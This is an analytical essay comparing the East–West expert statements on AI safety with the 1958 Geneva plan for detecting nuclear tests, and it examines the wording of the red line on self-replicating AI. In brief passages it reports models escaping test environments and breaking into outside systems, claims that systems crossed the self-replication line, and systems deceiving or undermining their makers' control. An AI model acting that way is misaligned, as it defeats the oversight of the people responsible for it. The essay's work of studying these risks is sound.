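# What East–West AI expert dialogues have proposed for use after an AI crisis, compared with the test-detection plan of 1958

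## What are the East–West AI dialogues, and what have they published?

Since October 2023, scientists from China and Western countries have met five times as the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) to discuss how governments should handle dangerous artificial intelligence. They signed a joint statement after each meeting. Across the five statements, they ask for limits on what AI systems may do ("red lines"), a duty to tell governments about powerful models, ways for countries to check on one another, and emergency plans. Smaller groups of American and Chinese experts have met on national security and biological weapons, and Singapore has twice hosted a broader group of researchers, but no one at any of these meetings could commit a government to anything.

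In an expert dialogue, which diplomats call Track II, specialists from rival countries meet without speaking for their governments, though some are former officials. Track I is negotiation between officials. Expert dialogues go back to the Cold War. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares IDAIS with the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both blocs discussed nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Pugwash received the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

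### Why write proposals before a crisis

R. David Edelman, a former US official, has spent seven years in a dialogue between the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing. In *From Geneva* (2026), a Brookings podcast, he gives two reasons for such meetings. The first is that governments keep "total deniability". An expert can suggest an idea and see how the other side reacts without either government having proposed it, whereas the same suggestion from a diplomat would be close to an offer. The second is that officials rarely have time for hundred-hour dialogues or fifty-page studies. Edelman also acknowledges that governments can use some of what the experts produce or ignore all of it.

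Time matters most after an AI shock, which is a sudden, widely noticed event that makes governments look for a response. It may be a serious incident or a leap in capability, and both happened in 2026. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, report that new models abruptly raised the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) reports that in other cases models escaped badly secured test environments and broke into outside systems.

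After an event like that, officials may have days or weeks to act, and in that time they can mostly use only what somebody has already written down. Nobody has measured how strong this tendency is, but one small case fits it. Ryan Hass, another former official in the Brookings–Tsinghua group, calls the Biden administration's one attempt at official AI talks with China "shambolic", because the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda. Governments that could not agree on what to talk about in calm conditions would probably not design an inspection scheme in the week after an accident. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) likewise argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need to be in the habit of talking before a crisis comes.

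In the summer of 1958, Eastern and Western experts at Geneva agreed on a worldwide system for detecting nuclear tests, specifying numbers, equipment and sites. Despite this preparation, the governments did not conclude the full test ban the system was designed for. The 1958 plan is a demanding standard for the AI texts, which are much newer and mostly much shorter.

### The five IDAIS meetings

Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin convened the first dialogue at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, on 18–20 October 2023. Bengio, of the Université de Montréal, and Yao, of Tsinghua, both hold the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Russell teaches at the University of California, Berkeley, and Zhang, a former president of the Chinese search company Baidu, founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gives the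 dates of the meeting and lists 19 names. The other signatories included Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The group released its statement on 31 October, just before the first intergovernmental AI Safety Summit.

IDAIS (2023) is a statement on extreme risk from AI in general. Its signatories proposed mandatory registration of models above a capability threshold, outside audits of developers, and red lines that, if crossed, would require the immediate shutdown of a system and all its copies. They did not yet define the red lines.

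The second meeting, held in Beijing in March 2024, addressed that gap. According to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley supported the series. The first-time signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, a Turing Award winner who later won a Nobel Prize; Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister; and Xue Lan, who directs Tsinghua's institute for AI governance. Zhang Peng, chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, also attended.

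IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out five red lines, on AI systems that copy or improve themselves, seek power, help design weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks or deceive their makers. The signatories also wanted countries to make access to their markets depend on an international audit of the other country's rules. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who attended, found "remarkable agreement" on the red lines. On the second day the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers' own history, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. An official risks very little by expressing enthusiasm at a private meeting, so this is weak evidence that Beijing would adopt the text.

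**Venice, September 2024.** The Safe AI Forum hosted the third meeting with the Berggruen Institute, a think tank. The forum now runs the series and accepts no money from corporate AI labs. Bengio, Hinton and Russell signed again, joined by Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland. The Chinese signatories included Yao, Fu, Xue and Tang Jie, chief scientist of Zhipu AI.

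IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) moved from forbidden behaviour to institutions. It called for emergency agreements between national AI safety authorities and for research on verification, the means by which one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. It also called for developers to submit a safety case before deploying their most capable models. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe for a stated use. Of the first three statements, this one is the most useful to a government that wants to build institutions.

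**Shanghai, July 2025.** The Safe AI Forum hosted this meeting with two Chinese research bodies, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Participants discussed deception by AI systems and the chance that they escape human control. The signatories asked for safety assurance from developers, for "global verifiable red lines" with an international body to coordinate standards and checks, and for research on systems that are safe by design. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) observes that much of this repeats earlier statements. But earlier texts had put the danger mostly in the future, while the Shanghai signatories asserted that some existing systems already show both the ability and the inclination to undermine their makers' control.

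Hinton, Bengio and Dan Hendrycks, director of the US Center for AI Safety and an adviser to the developer xAI, signed from the Western side. Yao, Fu, Xue and Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the Chinese developer Stepfun, signed from the Chinese side. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* also lists two lesser-known signatories from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. Their signatures matter because the academy advises on policy, evaluates AI systems and helps to set standards in China, so a proposal they already know can reach Chinese policymakers more directly.

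The scientists again met senior Chinese officials afterwards. The published accounts of the five meetings record no equivalent session with senior American officials. The scientists presented their text to policymakers at Venice, but Robinson is the only one the organisers name.

The Safe AI Forum and Oxford University's Martin AI Governance Initiative hosted the fifth meeting at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports that all four founders signed the declaration. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) gives the text in Chinese and English.

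It deals with people who misuse AI. The signatories predicted that non-state actors with minimal capacity would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, and that biological misuse would follow. They proposed that governments and developers set levels of cyber capability at which a model must be tested and its release may be delayed. They wanted a legal compact, not only voluntary promises, to hold developers to this. They also wanted each leading country to build its own capacity to evaluate models. They assigned the United States and China a particular responsibility for coordination, while the Oxford, Beijing and Venice texts do not assign it to them by name. This statement does not include registration or red lines, which were the core of the first two.

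The London text also warns that a serious catastrophe would destroy public trust in AI, much as Chernobyl damaged nuclear power, and says that preparing before capabilities emerge must become the default. The signatories were right that trouble was close. But the incidents Reuters describes from the following months involved models that bypassed their own test environments, and the text lists loss of control only as one of the risks further ahead. The older statements are more useful on that danger.

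### The other channels

The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue includes only American and Chinese participants. It deals with AI and national security, the field in which the two governments agreed in 2024 that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. Both sides worry about AI-assisted hacking and about non-state groups obtaining biological weapons. Hass describes the dialogue's progress as jagged, with sudden steps forward after meetings that seem to achieve nothing. The group aims to give officials ideas. Unlike IDAIS, it has no well-known public statement of proposals.

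A second bilateral channel did publish a joint statement. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit organisation, and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA) issued the *Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity and Responsible AI-Biotechnology Innovation* in February 2026, after Track II talks on biosecurity. It has one signature from each organisation and makes seven calls, including for technical guardrails on AI tools for biology and rules against "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules, which both organisations believe nobody should ever create.

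Their most concrete request is that countries require screening of orders for synthetic DNA and other nucleic acids, and of the customers who place them. The London signatories also asked for mandatory synthesis screening two months later. An official looking for a measure that experts on both sides already support, and that needs no new theory of AI, could start with screening.

Singapore's project is of a different kind and has a broader membership. Its government called a conference in April 2025, two months after the United States and Britain refused to sign the joint declaration at the Paris AI summit (Euronews, 2025). The conference produced *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda on assessing risk, building trustworthy systems and controlling them after deployment. A second conference in May 2026 led to a new edition that July, with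 more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei. The new edition added a fourth area, the resilience of society when prevention fails.

Casper and Mindermann state that the 2026 text is "not a policy document". Its research priorities for biological risk include studies of uplift (the extra ability to do harm that an AI system gives a person, beyond what other tools provide) and practical thresholds for unacceptable risk. In July 2026, researchers therefore still saw such thresholds as something to work out, and a government could not simply have copied them.

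Bengio, Yao and Russell signed all five IDAIS statements, and they sit with Zhang on the steering committee of the 2026 Singapore Consensus. Where these documents agree, it is partly because the same people helped produce them, and because people who accept an invitation to discuss catastrophe already take it seriously. Support does extend beyond this group. In October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries signed an open letter, which did not come out of a dialogue, calling for an international body to oversee containment standards and keep a registry of incidents. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign, and he attributes the recent incidents mainly to engineering failures.

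### Legal status and contents

None of these texts has legal force, and no state signed or ratified them. The policy archive AGORA lists the IDAIS statement on red lines as "enacted" on 11 March 2024, but that is the date of the meeting, and no legislature was involved. A few signatories held public posts, such as Ong Chen Hui of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, who signed at Venice, but their signatures did not bind their employers. The Singapore contributors wrote in their individual capacities.

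Governments now have their own channel. US officials announced an incident line on AI risk before the Trump–Xi summit of September 2026, though the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly and colleagues note. By November, Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026) described both countries as moving forward with a formal dialogue and an emergency channel. The experts' proposals would take official effect only if governments adopted them in a formal agreement or in domestic law.

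The proposals officials could carry over are mostly general. The Oxford, Beijing, Venice and London texts include a figure for only one proposal. The Oxford and Beijing signatories wanted AI developers to spend at least a third of their research and development budgets on safety. The thresholds for registration, testing and delayed release have no numbers.

| Document | Membership | Main proposals |
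|---|---|---|
| IDAIS, Oxford, October 2023 | Chinese and Western | Registration of models; audits; shutdown when a system crosses a red line |
| IDAIS, Beijing, March 2024 | Chinese and Western, some Singaporean | Five red lines; registration of models and training runs; market access tied to an international audit |
| IDAIS, Venice, September 2024 | Chinese and Western, some Singaporean | Emergency agreements; safety cases; verification research |
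| Shanghai statement, July 2025, in Concordia AI's summary | Chinese and Western | Safety assurance by developers; verifiable red lines; safe-by-design research |
| NTI and CACDA, February 2026 | American and Chinese | Mandatory DNA-synthesis screening; guardrails on AI for biology; rules against mirror life |
| London statement, April 2026, in Tsinghua AIR's copy | Chinese and Western | Testing and delayed release above cyber thresholds; national evaluation capacity; threat sharing; DNA-synthesis screening |
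| Singapore Consensus, 2025 and 2026, the latter by Casper and Mindermann | Broader: 13 countries in 2026 | Research priorities only |

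## What did scientists have on paper in 1958, and what became of it?

Experts appointed by eight governments met in Geneva between 1 July and 21 August 1958 and wrote the plan for policing a nuclear test ban, after President Eisenhower and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had agreed by letter to send them. Before that, scientists had only a small academic field, one useful explosion and one official American estimate to draw on.

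The science was seismology, the study of waves that travel through the Earth. In *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, a history of early efforts to monitor a comprehensive test ban treaty, Richards and Zavales (1996) count only a few tens of institutions that practised seismology. Most kept their records on paper, and outsiders rarely saw them.

The explosion was Rainier, a 1.7-kiloton test under the Nevada desert on 19 September 1957. (A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb released about 15 kilotons.) It was the first test in which all the radioactive debris stayed underground. The most distant station to record Rainier was at Fairbanks, Alaska, and Jacobson and Stein (1966), in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, think it debatable whether anyone there would have noticed the signal without advance warning.

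The estimate came from a US government panel under the physicist Hans Bethe. In April 1958 the panel reported that 24 stations in the Soviet Union, together with mobile inspection teams, could detect underground explosions down to one or two kilotons. Its members could draw on only one test, Rainier, and other experts' estimates varied widely. One expert told a Senate subcommittee that ten stations would be enough, while the seismologist Frank Press thought that even a hundred might miss some explosions of two kilotons or more.

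The Geneva experts started with less than one might suppose, but they had a commission from their governments, which the scientists at IDAIS have never had. Geneva was also not really a Track II expert dialogue, because the Soviet panel included a senior diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin. The American members were all scientists. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told them to treat the job as purely technical and did not expect them to need political guidance. The Americans had about five weeks to prepare, and several spent part of that time learning one another's fields.

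### How many posts, and for how small a bomb?

The conference began with two days of argument about its purpose. The Soviet side wanted the West to agree in advance that a successful conference would mean an end to testing. The West refused, and the Soviet delegates gave way after asking for a day's delay. From then on the talks were almost entirely technical, according to *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban* by Scoville, an adviser to the Western delegation.

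Most kinds of nuclear test were fairly easy to detect. An explosion in the air gives off sound waves, a radio pulse and radioactive debris, and sound from an explosion in the ocean carries for thousands of kilometres. But distant stations can detect a deep underground test only by its seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce.

The experts relied on the first movement of the ground to tell explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, so the ground at every distant station should move up first. An earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others, so the ground at some stations should move down first. The Western experts wanted a clear reading of this "first motion" at five stations.

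The number of posts needed therefore depends on the size of the bomb. Waves from a smaller explosion fade into the background noise over a shorter distance, so the posts must be closer together to get five clear readings. The conference considered three designs, which show how steeply the number of posts rises as the bomb gets smaller.

| Design | Control posts | Underground events identified, by Western estimates |
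|---|---|---|
| Soviet proposal | 100–110 | 90% at 20 kilotons, 50% at 5, 5% at 1 |
| American calculation | about 650 | 90% at 1 kiloton |
| British compromise | 160–170, plus ten ships | 90% at 5 kilotons, a small percentage at 1 |

Lowering the threshold from 20 kilotons to five while keeping identification at 90% takes about 60 extra posts, and lowering it from five to one takes nearly 500 more.

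Yevgeni Fedorov, the Soviet chairman, made the first proposal, which based the spacing of stations on how far the sound of an atmospheric test carries. For underground tests, he wanted to rely on existing earthquake stations. The Western scientists objected that a country running its own stations could switch a few wires and make an explosion look like an earthquake. Two young American physicists, Harold Brown and Richard Latter, worked out the figure of 650 stations. The Americans insisted that this was only a calculation, and Fedorov made clear that Moscow would not accept such a network anyway. On 5 August William Penney, who headed the British scientists, read out the compromise. The two sides agreed on its outlines six days later.

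Nobody in Washington had decided whether a five-kiloton threshold was good enough. James Fisk, the American chairman, tried for those six days to get a judgement from his government and failed. He had also suggested a report describing the strengths and limits of all three systems, but Fedorov would accept only a report with one system. A group of physicists ended up making a political choice about how much secret testing the United States could tolerate. Their government could therefore reject the threshold later without contradicting any decision of its own.

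Scoville thought the Soviet side had given up more. It estimated that a system to detect five-kiloton tests needed 130 posts, but it accepted the Western figure, which meant 15 to 20 posts on Soviet soil, each with 30 or more staff. It also accepted some sampling flights over national territory and, in principle, inspections. He concluded that Moscow had no plan to cheat. This is one adviser's impression, but he reports that the other Western representatives he discussed this with had changed their minds in the same direction.

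### What the finished plan contained

The experts recommended 170 to 180 posts. The N.Z. Press Association's *Geneva Report*, a newspaper summary from that August, lists 37 in Asia, 24 in North America, 16 each in South America and Africa, seven in Australia, six in Europe, four in Antarctica and 60 on islands, with about ten more on ships. The experts did not divide the posts among countries. The Americans thought the network needed posts in China, whose government Washington did not recognise, but they could not mention the country.

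Posts would stand about 1,000 kilometres apart in earthquake regions and about 1,700 kilometres in quieter parts of the continents. Each would have some 30 specialists, supporting staff and a specified set of instruments, including an array of about ten seismometers. Aircraft would collect debris, mainly over the oceans. Over land, a country would fly its own aircraft on a route fixed in advance, with foreign observers on board. This clause was the only part of the report whose wording the Western scientists sent to Washington for approval.

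The plan's best-known figure, 90% at five kilotons, was the approximate share of earthquakes of that strength that the network could recognise as earthquakes, not its chance of detecting a five-kiloton test. The rest would remain unexplained, and any of them might be a bomb. The Soviet experts expected 20 such unexplained events a year, and the American experts expected 100.

Only a site visit could settle these cases, and even that might not be enough. After Rainier, investigators who knew exactly where the bomb had gone off needed more than two months to find radioactive material. The experts wrote that the international control body "can send an inspection group". The West wanted every unidentified suspicious event to trigger an inspection automatically. The Soviet side wanted a commission to decide each case, with a veto for every member. Both sides could accept the word "can", which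 left their disagreement for later.

### From acceptance to dispute

Governments took up the plan at once. On 22 August, the day after the conference ended, Eisenhower (1958), in his *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*, proposed that negotiations on a control system "on the basis of the experts' report" begin on 31 October. He offered to stop American tests for a year from that date unless the Soviet Union resumed its own. Khrushchev accepted the date. The UN Secretary-General sent the plan to the General Assembly on 28 August as the *Report of the Conference of Experts* (1958). All three nuclear powers ran extensive series of tests in the ten weeks before the talks.

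Eisenhower's offer made any longer suspension conditional on progress in other areas of arms control. The Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission, which both opposed a test ban on its own, had insisted on this condition. Washington dropped it in January 1959. The negotiators spent three weeks arguing over the agenda but still adopted four articles of a treaty before Christmas 1958.

On 5 January 1959 the Americans presented new data from Hardtack II, their autumn test series in Nevada. The series had included two underground explosions strong enough to be informative, the five-kiloton Logan and the 19-kiloton Blanca. They had fired Blanca on 30 October, the day before the talks opened. American seismologists concluded that they had overrated the strength of Rainier's signal, which they now put at magnitude 4.06 instead of 4.25, so more earthquakes resembled a bomb of any given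 size. They also concluded that the first motion had to be three times as strong as the background noise to be readable, not twice as strong, as they had assumed.

The Americans now estimated that the Geneva system would reach its 90% level at about 20 kilotons, and that there would be at least ten times as many unexplained events as the experts had thought. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress to expect between 700 and 3,000 a year. The negotiators adopted no further articles from the day the data arrived until just before the spring recess in March.

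The correction to Rainier's magnitude was 0.19, and the original figure had a margin of error of 0.4. The scientists who first briefed the Western negotiators on the new results regarded them as within experimental error. But the diplomats were already basing a treaty on the experts' numbers. If the 1958 report had given a wider range, the revision would probably have done less damage.

Theoretical work also cast doubt on the system. Edward Teller, who directed a weapons laboratory and opposed a test ban, had asked colleagues to look for ways of evading it. Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, calculated that if a bomb went off inside a very large cavity, the pressure on the walls would be low enough for the rock to spring back without permanent damage. The seismic signal might then shrink by a factor of as much as 300. Barth points out in *Science and Politics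 in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* that, with a reduction that large, an explosion 20 times the size of the Hiroshima bomb would go undetected. Bethe had told the 1958 conference that this kind of muffling would not work, but he now accepted the theory, and he and Latter had to present it to the Soviet scientists.

Muffled tests have turned out to be harder than the theory suggested, but in 1959 nobody could rule them out. In March of that year, a panel under the physicist Lloyd Berkner estimated that muffling would reduce the signal about tenfold. The United States later planned to test the idea with a small, 100-ton explosion in a cavity expected to cost $3.2 million and take a year to build. By 1965 it had spent more than that without beginning construction.

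### Two formulas, two numbers of earthquakes

The Soviet side refused for months to discuss the new data, then agreed to another meeting of scientists in November and December 1959. This time the scientists could not write a joint assessment. The Soviet scientists first objected that the American seismographs did not match the 1958 specifications. In the second week, the participants discovered that the Russian and English versions of the 1958 report allowed different readings of those specifications. The Americans promptly built an instrument to the Soviet reading and ran it next to one of their own in Oklahoma. It performed worse than theirs during a small earthquake, but the Soviet scientists held to their objection.

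The argument that mattered more was about how strong a signal a bomb of a given size produces. For Blanca, the Soviet scientists left out stations roughly 1,100 to 2,500 kilometres away, where the structure of the Earth's interior weakens the waves. They arrived at an average magnitude of 5.1. The Americans kept every station and got 4.8. From choices of this kind came two formulas, in which M is the magnitude and Y the yield (the energy of the explosion) in kilotons:

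- American: M = 3.65 + log Y
- Soviet: M = 4.2 + (2/3) log Y

The logarithm of 1 is 0, of 5 about 0.70, and of 20 about 1.30. For a five-kiloton explosion, the American formula gives 3.65 + 0.70 = 4.35, and the Soviet one gives 4.2 + 0.47 = 4.67. The last two columns below use formulas that seismologists derived decades later from many more tests, as Richards and Zavales report them. The magnitude scales differ slightly, so the comparison is rough.

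| Yield | American, 1959 | Soviet, 1959 | Nevada, later formula | Main Soviet site, later formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kiloton | 3.65 | 4.20 | 3.92 | 4.45 |
| 5 kilotons | 4.35 | 4.67 | 4.49 | 4.97 |
| 20 kilotons | 4.95 | 5.07 | 4.97 | 5.43 |

The two 1959 formulas almost agree at 20 kilotons and give the same magnitude at about 45, so the dispute mattered little for large tests. At one kiloton they differ by 0.55 of a magnitude. As a rule of thumb, earthquakes become about ten times as common with each whole step down in magnitude, so that gap means about 3.5 times as many earthquakes (10 to the power 0.55) that an inspector might confuse with a bomb.

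The two sides' estimates fit this fairly well at first. The 1958 conference had expected 10,000 earthquakes a year stronger than a one-kiloton test. In 1959 the Americans raised the number to 25,000 and the Soviet scientists lowered it to 7,400, a ratio of 3.4. In their final report the Soviet scientists lowered their estimate again, to 3,000, which the formulas alone cannot explain. The two delegations also disagreed about which of three magnitude scales to use, and this may account for the rest.

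Both sides were wrong about small explosions in Nevada, where the later value for one kiloton lies halfway between their estimates. At the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, explosions produced stronger signals than even the Soviet scientists had argued for. The Americans had therefore underestimated the signals most in the country they most wanted to monitor. They could hardly have known this in 1959, because the Soviet Union had not yet tested underground. A hint came a few months later, when Soviet scientists reported surprisingly strong waves from a large chemical explosion in Kirgizia, but Latter did not accept the report because it lacked confirming details.

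Barth finds that each scientist's position in 1959 matched his nationality, although the Americans disagreed among themselves about whether a test ban was desirable. He finds no evidence in the official records that the Soviet scientists were insincere, and he regards the Americans' worries as genuine. There were so few explosions to study that honest people could interpret the data either way, and each side's interpretation suited its government.

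### Staff, vetoes and the treaty of 1963

The negotiators also disagreed about matters that better seismology could not have settled. Press' *Deadlock at Geneva*, a newspaper report from February 1959, describes a conference stuck on how to staff the posts. The Soviet negotiators wanted citizens of the host country to run each post, with four or five foreign supervisors. The Americans and British wanted international staff. For posts in countries without nuclear weapons, they proposed that a third of the staff be Western, a third Soviet and a third neutral. The Soviet side rejected this even for India, Sweden and Mexico, and asked how it could be sure that such staff would not accuse it falsely or cover up for the West. The two sides disagreed just as much about whether the control body could act against the wishes of a nuclear power.

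The negotiators came to argue over how many inspections to allow. In February 1960 the Americans proposed to ban underground tests only above magnitude 4.75, which they estimated as about 20 kilotons, with around 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory. The Soviet Union accepted the threshold in March, on condition that nobody tested below it for the time being. It did not accept the quota, and later offered three inspections. It resumed testing in September 1961, and the Geneva talks ended in January 1962.

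In the spring of 1962, eight non-aligned countries proposed a compromise text under which a state "could invite" inspectors to a suspicious site. The West took this to mean that inspection was compulsory, while the Soviet Union took it to be voluntary. The eight refused to say which they had meant. The word "can" had created a similar ambiguity in 1958, but this time both sides noticed it immediately.

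One idea from an unofficial expert dialogue reached the negotiators. Three American and three Soviet scientists at a Pugwash conference in London suggested sealed automatic recording stations, or "black boxes", and the Soviet government officially proposed them in November 1962. The Americans thought seven on Soviet soil might be enough, but the Soviets would agree to only three. Governments took up the idea quickly, but it got them no closer to a full ban than the official plan had.

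By then Kennedy was asking for eight to ten inspections a year and Khrushchev was offering two or three. American seismologists expected only 10 to 15 unidentified events above magnitude 4.75 in the Soviet Union each year. Probably no seismological finding could have closed the gap between the two leaders' numbers. The Soviets feared that inspectors would spy. Richards and Zavales judge that a comprehensive ban apparently lacked the votes in the Senate, even if the two leaders had agreed on a number.

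In the summer of 1963 the three powers settled for a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It left underground tests legal as long as their debris stayed inside the testing country's borders. The treaty has no control posts, international staff or inspections, because each side relied on its own means of detection. Over the next three decades six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week. A treaty banning all tests followed only in 1996 and is still not in force.

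### Was the plan good enough?

Richards and Zavales find that by the late 1960s seismic monitoring had reached the standard the United States had asked for in 1963, although nobody had ever built the Geneva system. They estimate that the system would have worked down to about magnitude 3. The Americans had wanted magnitude 4, at which seismic waves are ten times as large.

The improvement came partly from a new way of telling bombs from earthquakes. First motion proved very unreliable, because noise often hides whether a trace first moves up or down. In the early 1960s seismologists discovered that explosions produce much weaker waves along the Earth's surface than earthquakes do. A 1963 study compared more than 100 earthquakes with 35 explosions and found that most of the earthquakes produced surface waves five to ten times as large as the largest from the explosions. In 1959 Romney had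 expected at least 100 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China that nobody could distinguish from a five-kiloton test, but by the early 1970s the number was roughly zero.

The experts of 1958 had thus chosen a poor method of identifying tests, but their network was better than their critics believed. A government in 1959 could not have counted on that network, and some of the evidence that followed pointed the other way. In December 1961 the Americans set off a three-kiloton bomb in New Mexico, and stations as far away as Japan detected it. But analysts using the standard methods placed it about 130 kilometres deep, when it was actually about 350 metres down. Under the rules the Soviet side had proposed, it would have passed as an earthquake.

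Still, the finding weakens the usual explanation that the full ban failed because the science was not ready. It is fairer to say that governments treated early estimates as final, first the optimistic ones of 1958 and then the pessimistic ones of 1959. In March 1959 the negotiators agreed that a treaty should include a review of the control system after two years, which was a sensible response to uncertain data, but they never concluded that treaty.

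### The readiness test

Six questions from this history apply to any proposal that governments might want to adopt in a hurry. What does it cover? At what threshold does it apply? How does anyone measure that, and with what error? Who runs the system? What happens after a suspicious case? Who has accepted the proposal, and with what authority?

An answer is full if an official could copy it into a treaty or law, and partial if the official would still have to negotiate or invent something important. The test is whether a usable answer exists, even if it may turn out to be wrong. The error figures of 1958 were wrong, but negotiators could work with them, attack them and correct them, which nobody can do with a threshold that has no number.

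| Question | The plan of 1958 | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| What does it cover? | Nuclear explosions in the air, under water and underground, with an acknowledged gap above 30–50 kilometres | Full |
| At what threshold? | One kiloton in the air and the ocean, five kilotons underground | Full |
| Measured how, and with what error? | Four methods and specified instruments; 90% of earthquakes recognised at five kilotons, with 20–100 unexplained events a year | Full |
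| Run by whom? | An international body with about 30 specialists at each post; nationality and voting rules left open | Partial |
| What follows a suspicious case? | An inspection group "can" visit; no agreement on who decides | Partial |
| Accepted by whom, with what authority? | Experts appointed by eight governments; the nuclear powers accepted it as a basis for talks, but it bound nobody | Partial |

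The plan fully answers three of the six questions and partly answers the other three. Its partial answers on staffing and inspection were still in dispute when the Geneva talks collapsed. The sixth question is the hardest for experts to answer alone, and answering it well does not guarantee a treaty. The United States accepted the 1958 report as a basis for negotiation in one day, but the treaty it signed five years later made no use of the report. By contrast, governments concluded the 1986 convention on reporting nuclear accidents within months of Chernobyl.

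In an AI proposal, the thing covered may be a behaviour, a model or a training run, and the threshold may be a test score or an amount of computing power. The margin of error includes both dangerous systems that a test misses and harmless ones that it flags. A suspicious case might be a model that appears to have copied itself, and somebody would have to decide who may examine it and whether its developer can refuse.

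## How precise is the red line on AI systems that copy or improve themselves?

The Beijing signatories of March 2024 put systems that copy or improve themselves at the top of their list of red lines, in two sentences with no numbers. The list in the IDAIS statement has five entries:

- Replication or improvement. No system "should be able to" make a copy of itself, or improve itself, without "explicit human approval and assistance". The line covers exact copies and also "new AI systems of similar or greater abilities".
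- Power seeking. No system should "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence".
- Weapons. No system should "substantially increase" anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
- Cyberattacks. No system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm".
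- Deception. No system should be able to "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or able it is to cross the other lines.

The signatories described these lines as "an international coordination mechanism", a common list that each country could build into its own rules. They called the list incomplete and promised to add to it. Developers would have to show that their systems would not cross a line, for example by rigorous tests or mathematical proofs. The signatories also knew that the wording was not ready for use, and they wanted methods to "operationalize" it (make it testable) before there was a meaningful risk of a system crossing a line.

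Nine months later, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* that two AI systems had already crossed the red line on self-replication. Whether they were right depends on how one interprets that line.

### What the words allow

The phrase "should be able to" limits what a system can do, whereas the power-seeking line concerns its actions. On a literal reading, a system crosses the line as soon as it has the skill to copy itself unaided, even if it never does. But a system with that skill still cannot copy itself without access to its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A regulator would test models to assess their skill and inspect the security of data centres to assess their access.

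It is also unclear what counts as a copy. Developers run many instances of a model at once, and according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI agents can now delegate hours of work to other agents. If an agent copies itself whenever it starts a helper on the same model, companies cross the line routinely. The signatories may have meant only copies that escape the developer's control, but they did not say so.

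The "and" in "approval and assistance" also matters, because an engineer who tells an agent to set up another instance of itself and then does nothing more has approved the copy but not assisted with it. A strict reader would conclude that the agent crossed the line, while a lenient reader would accept one click. The signatories did not settle who may approve, whether one approval can cover a year of work, or how much help counts as assistance.

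Much AI research now falls into this gap. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Anthropic's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. By August 2026 Anthropic also counted 26% of its research and development as work that Claude "leads", meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves the output. Claude is therefore helping to build its successors with human approval, which the Beijing wording permits.

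Bodkin and colleagues argue that approval without comprehension is "meaningless", and they cite an OpenAI researcher who barely looks at raw code any more. People at Anthropic still choose the goals and decide which results to trust, which is a fairly important kind of assistance. But Anthropic also expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot read code as fast as Claude writes it, and an obvious way for a company in a race to deal with that bottleneck would be to review less.

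The signatories did not say which abilities "similar or greater abilities" refers to or how to compare them. A new model may be better at mathematics and worse at biology, or slightly weaker and a hundred times cheaper to run.

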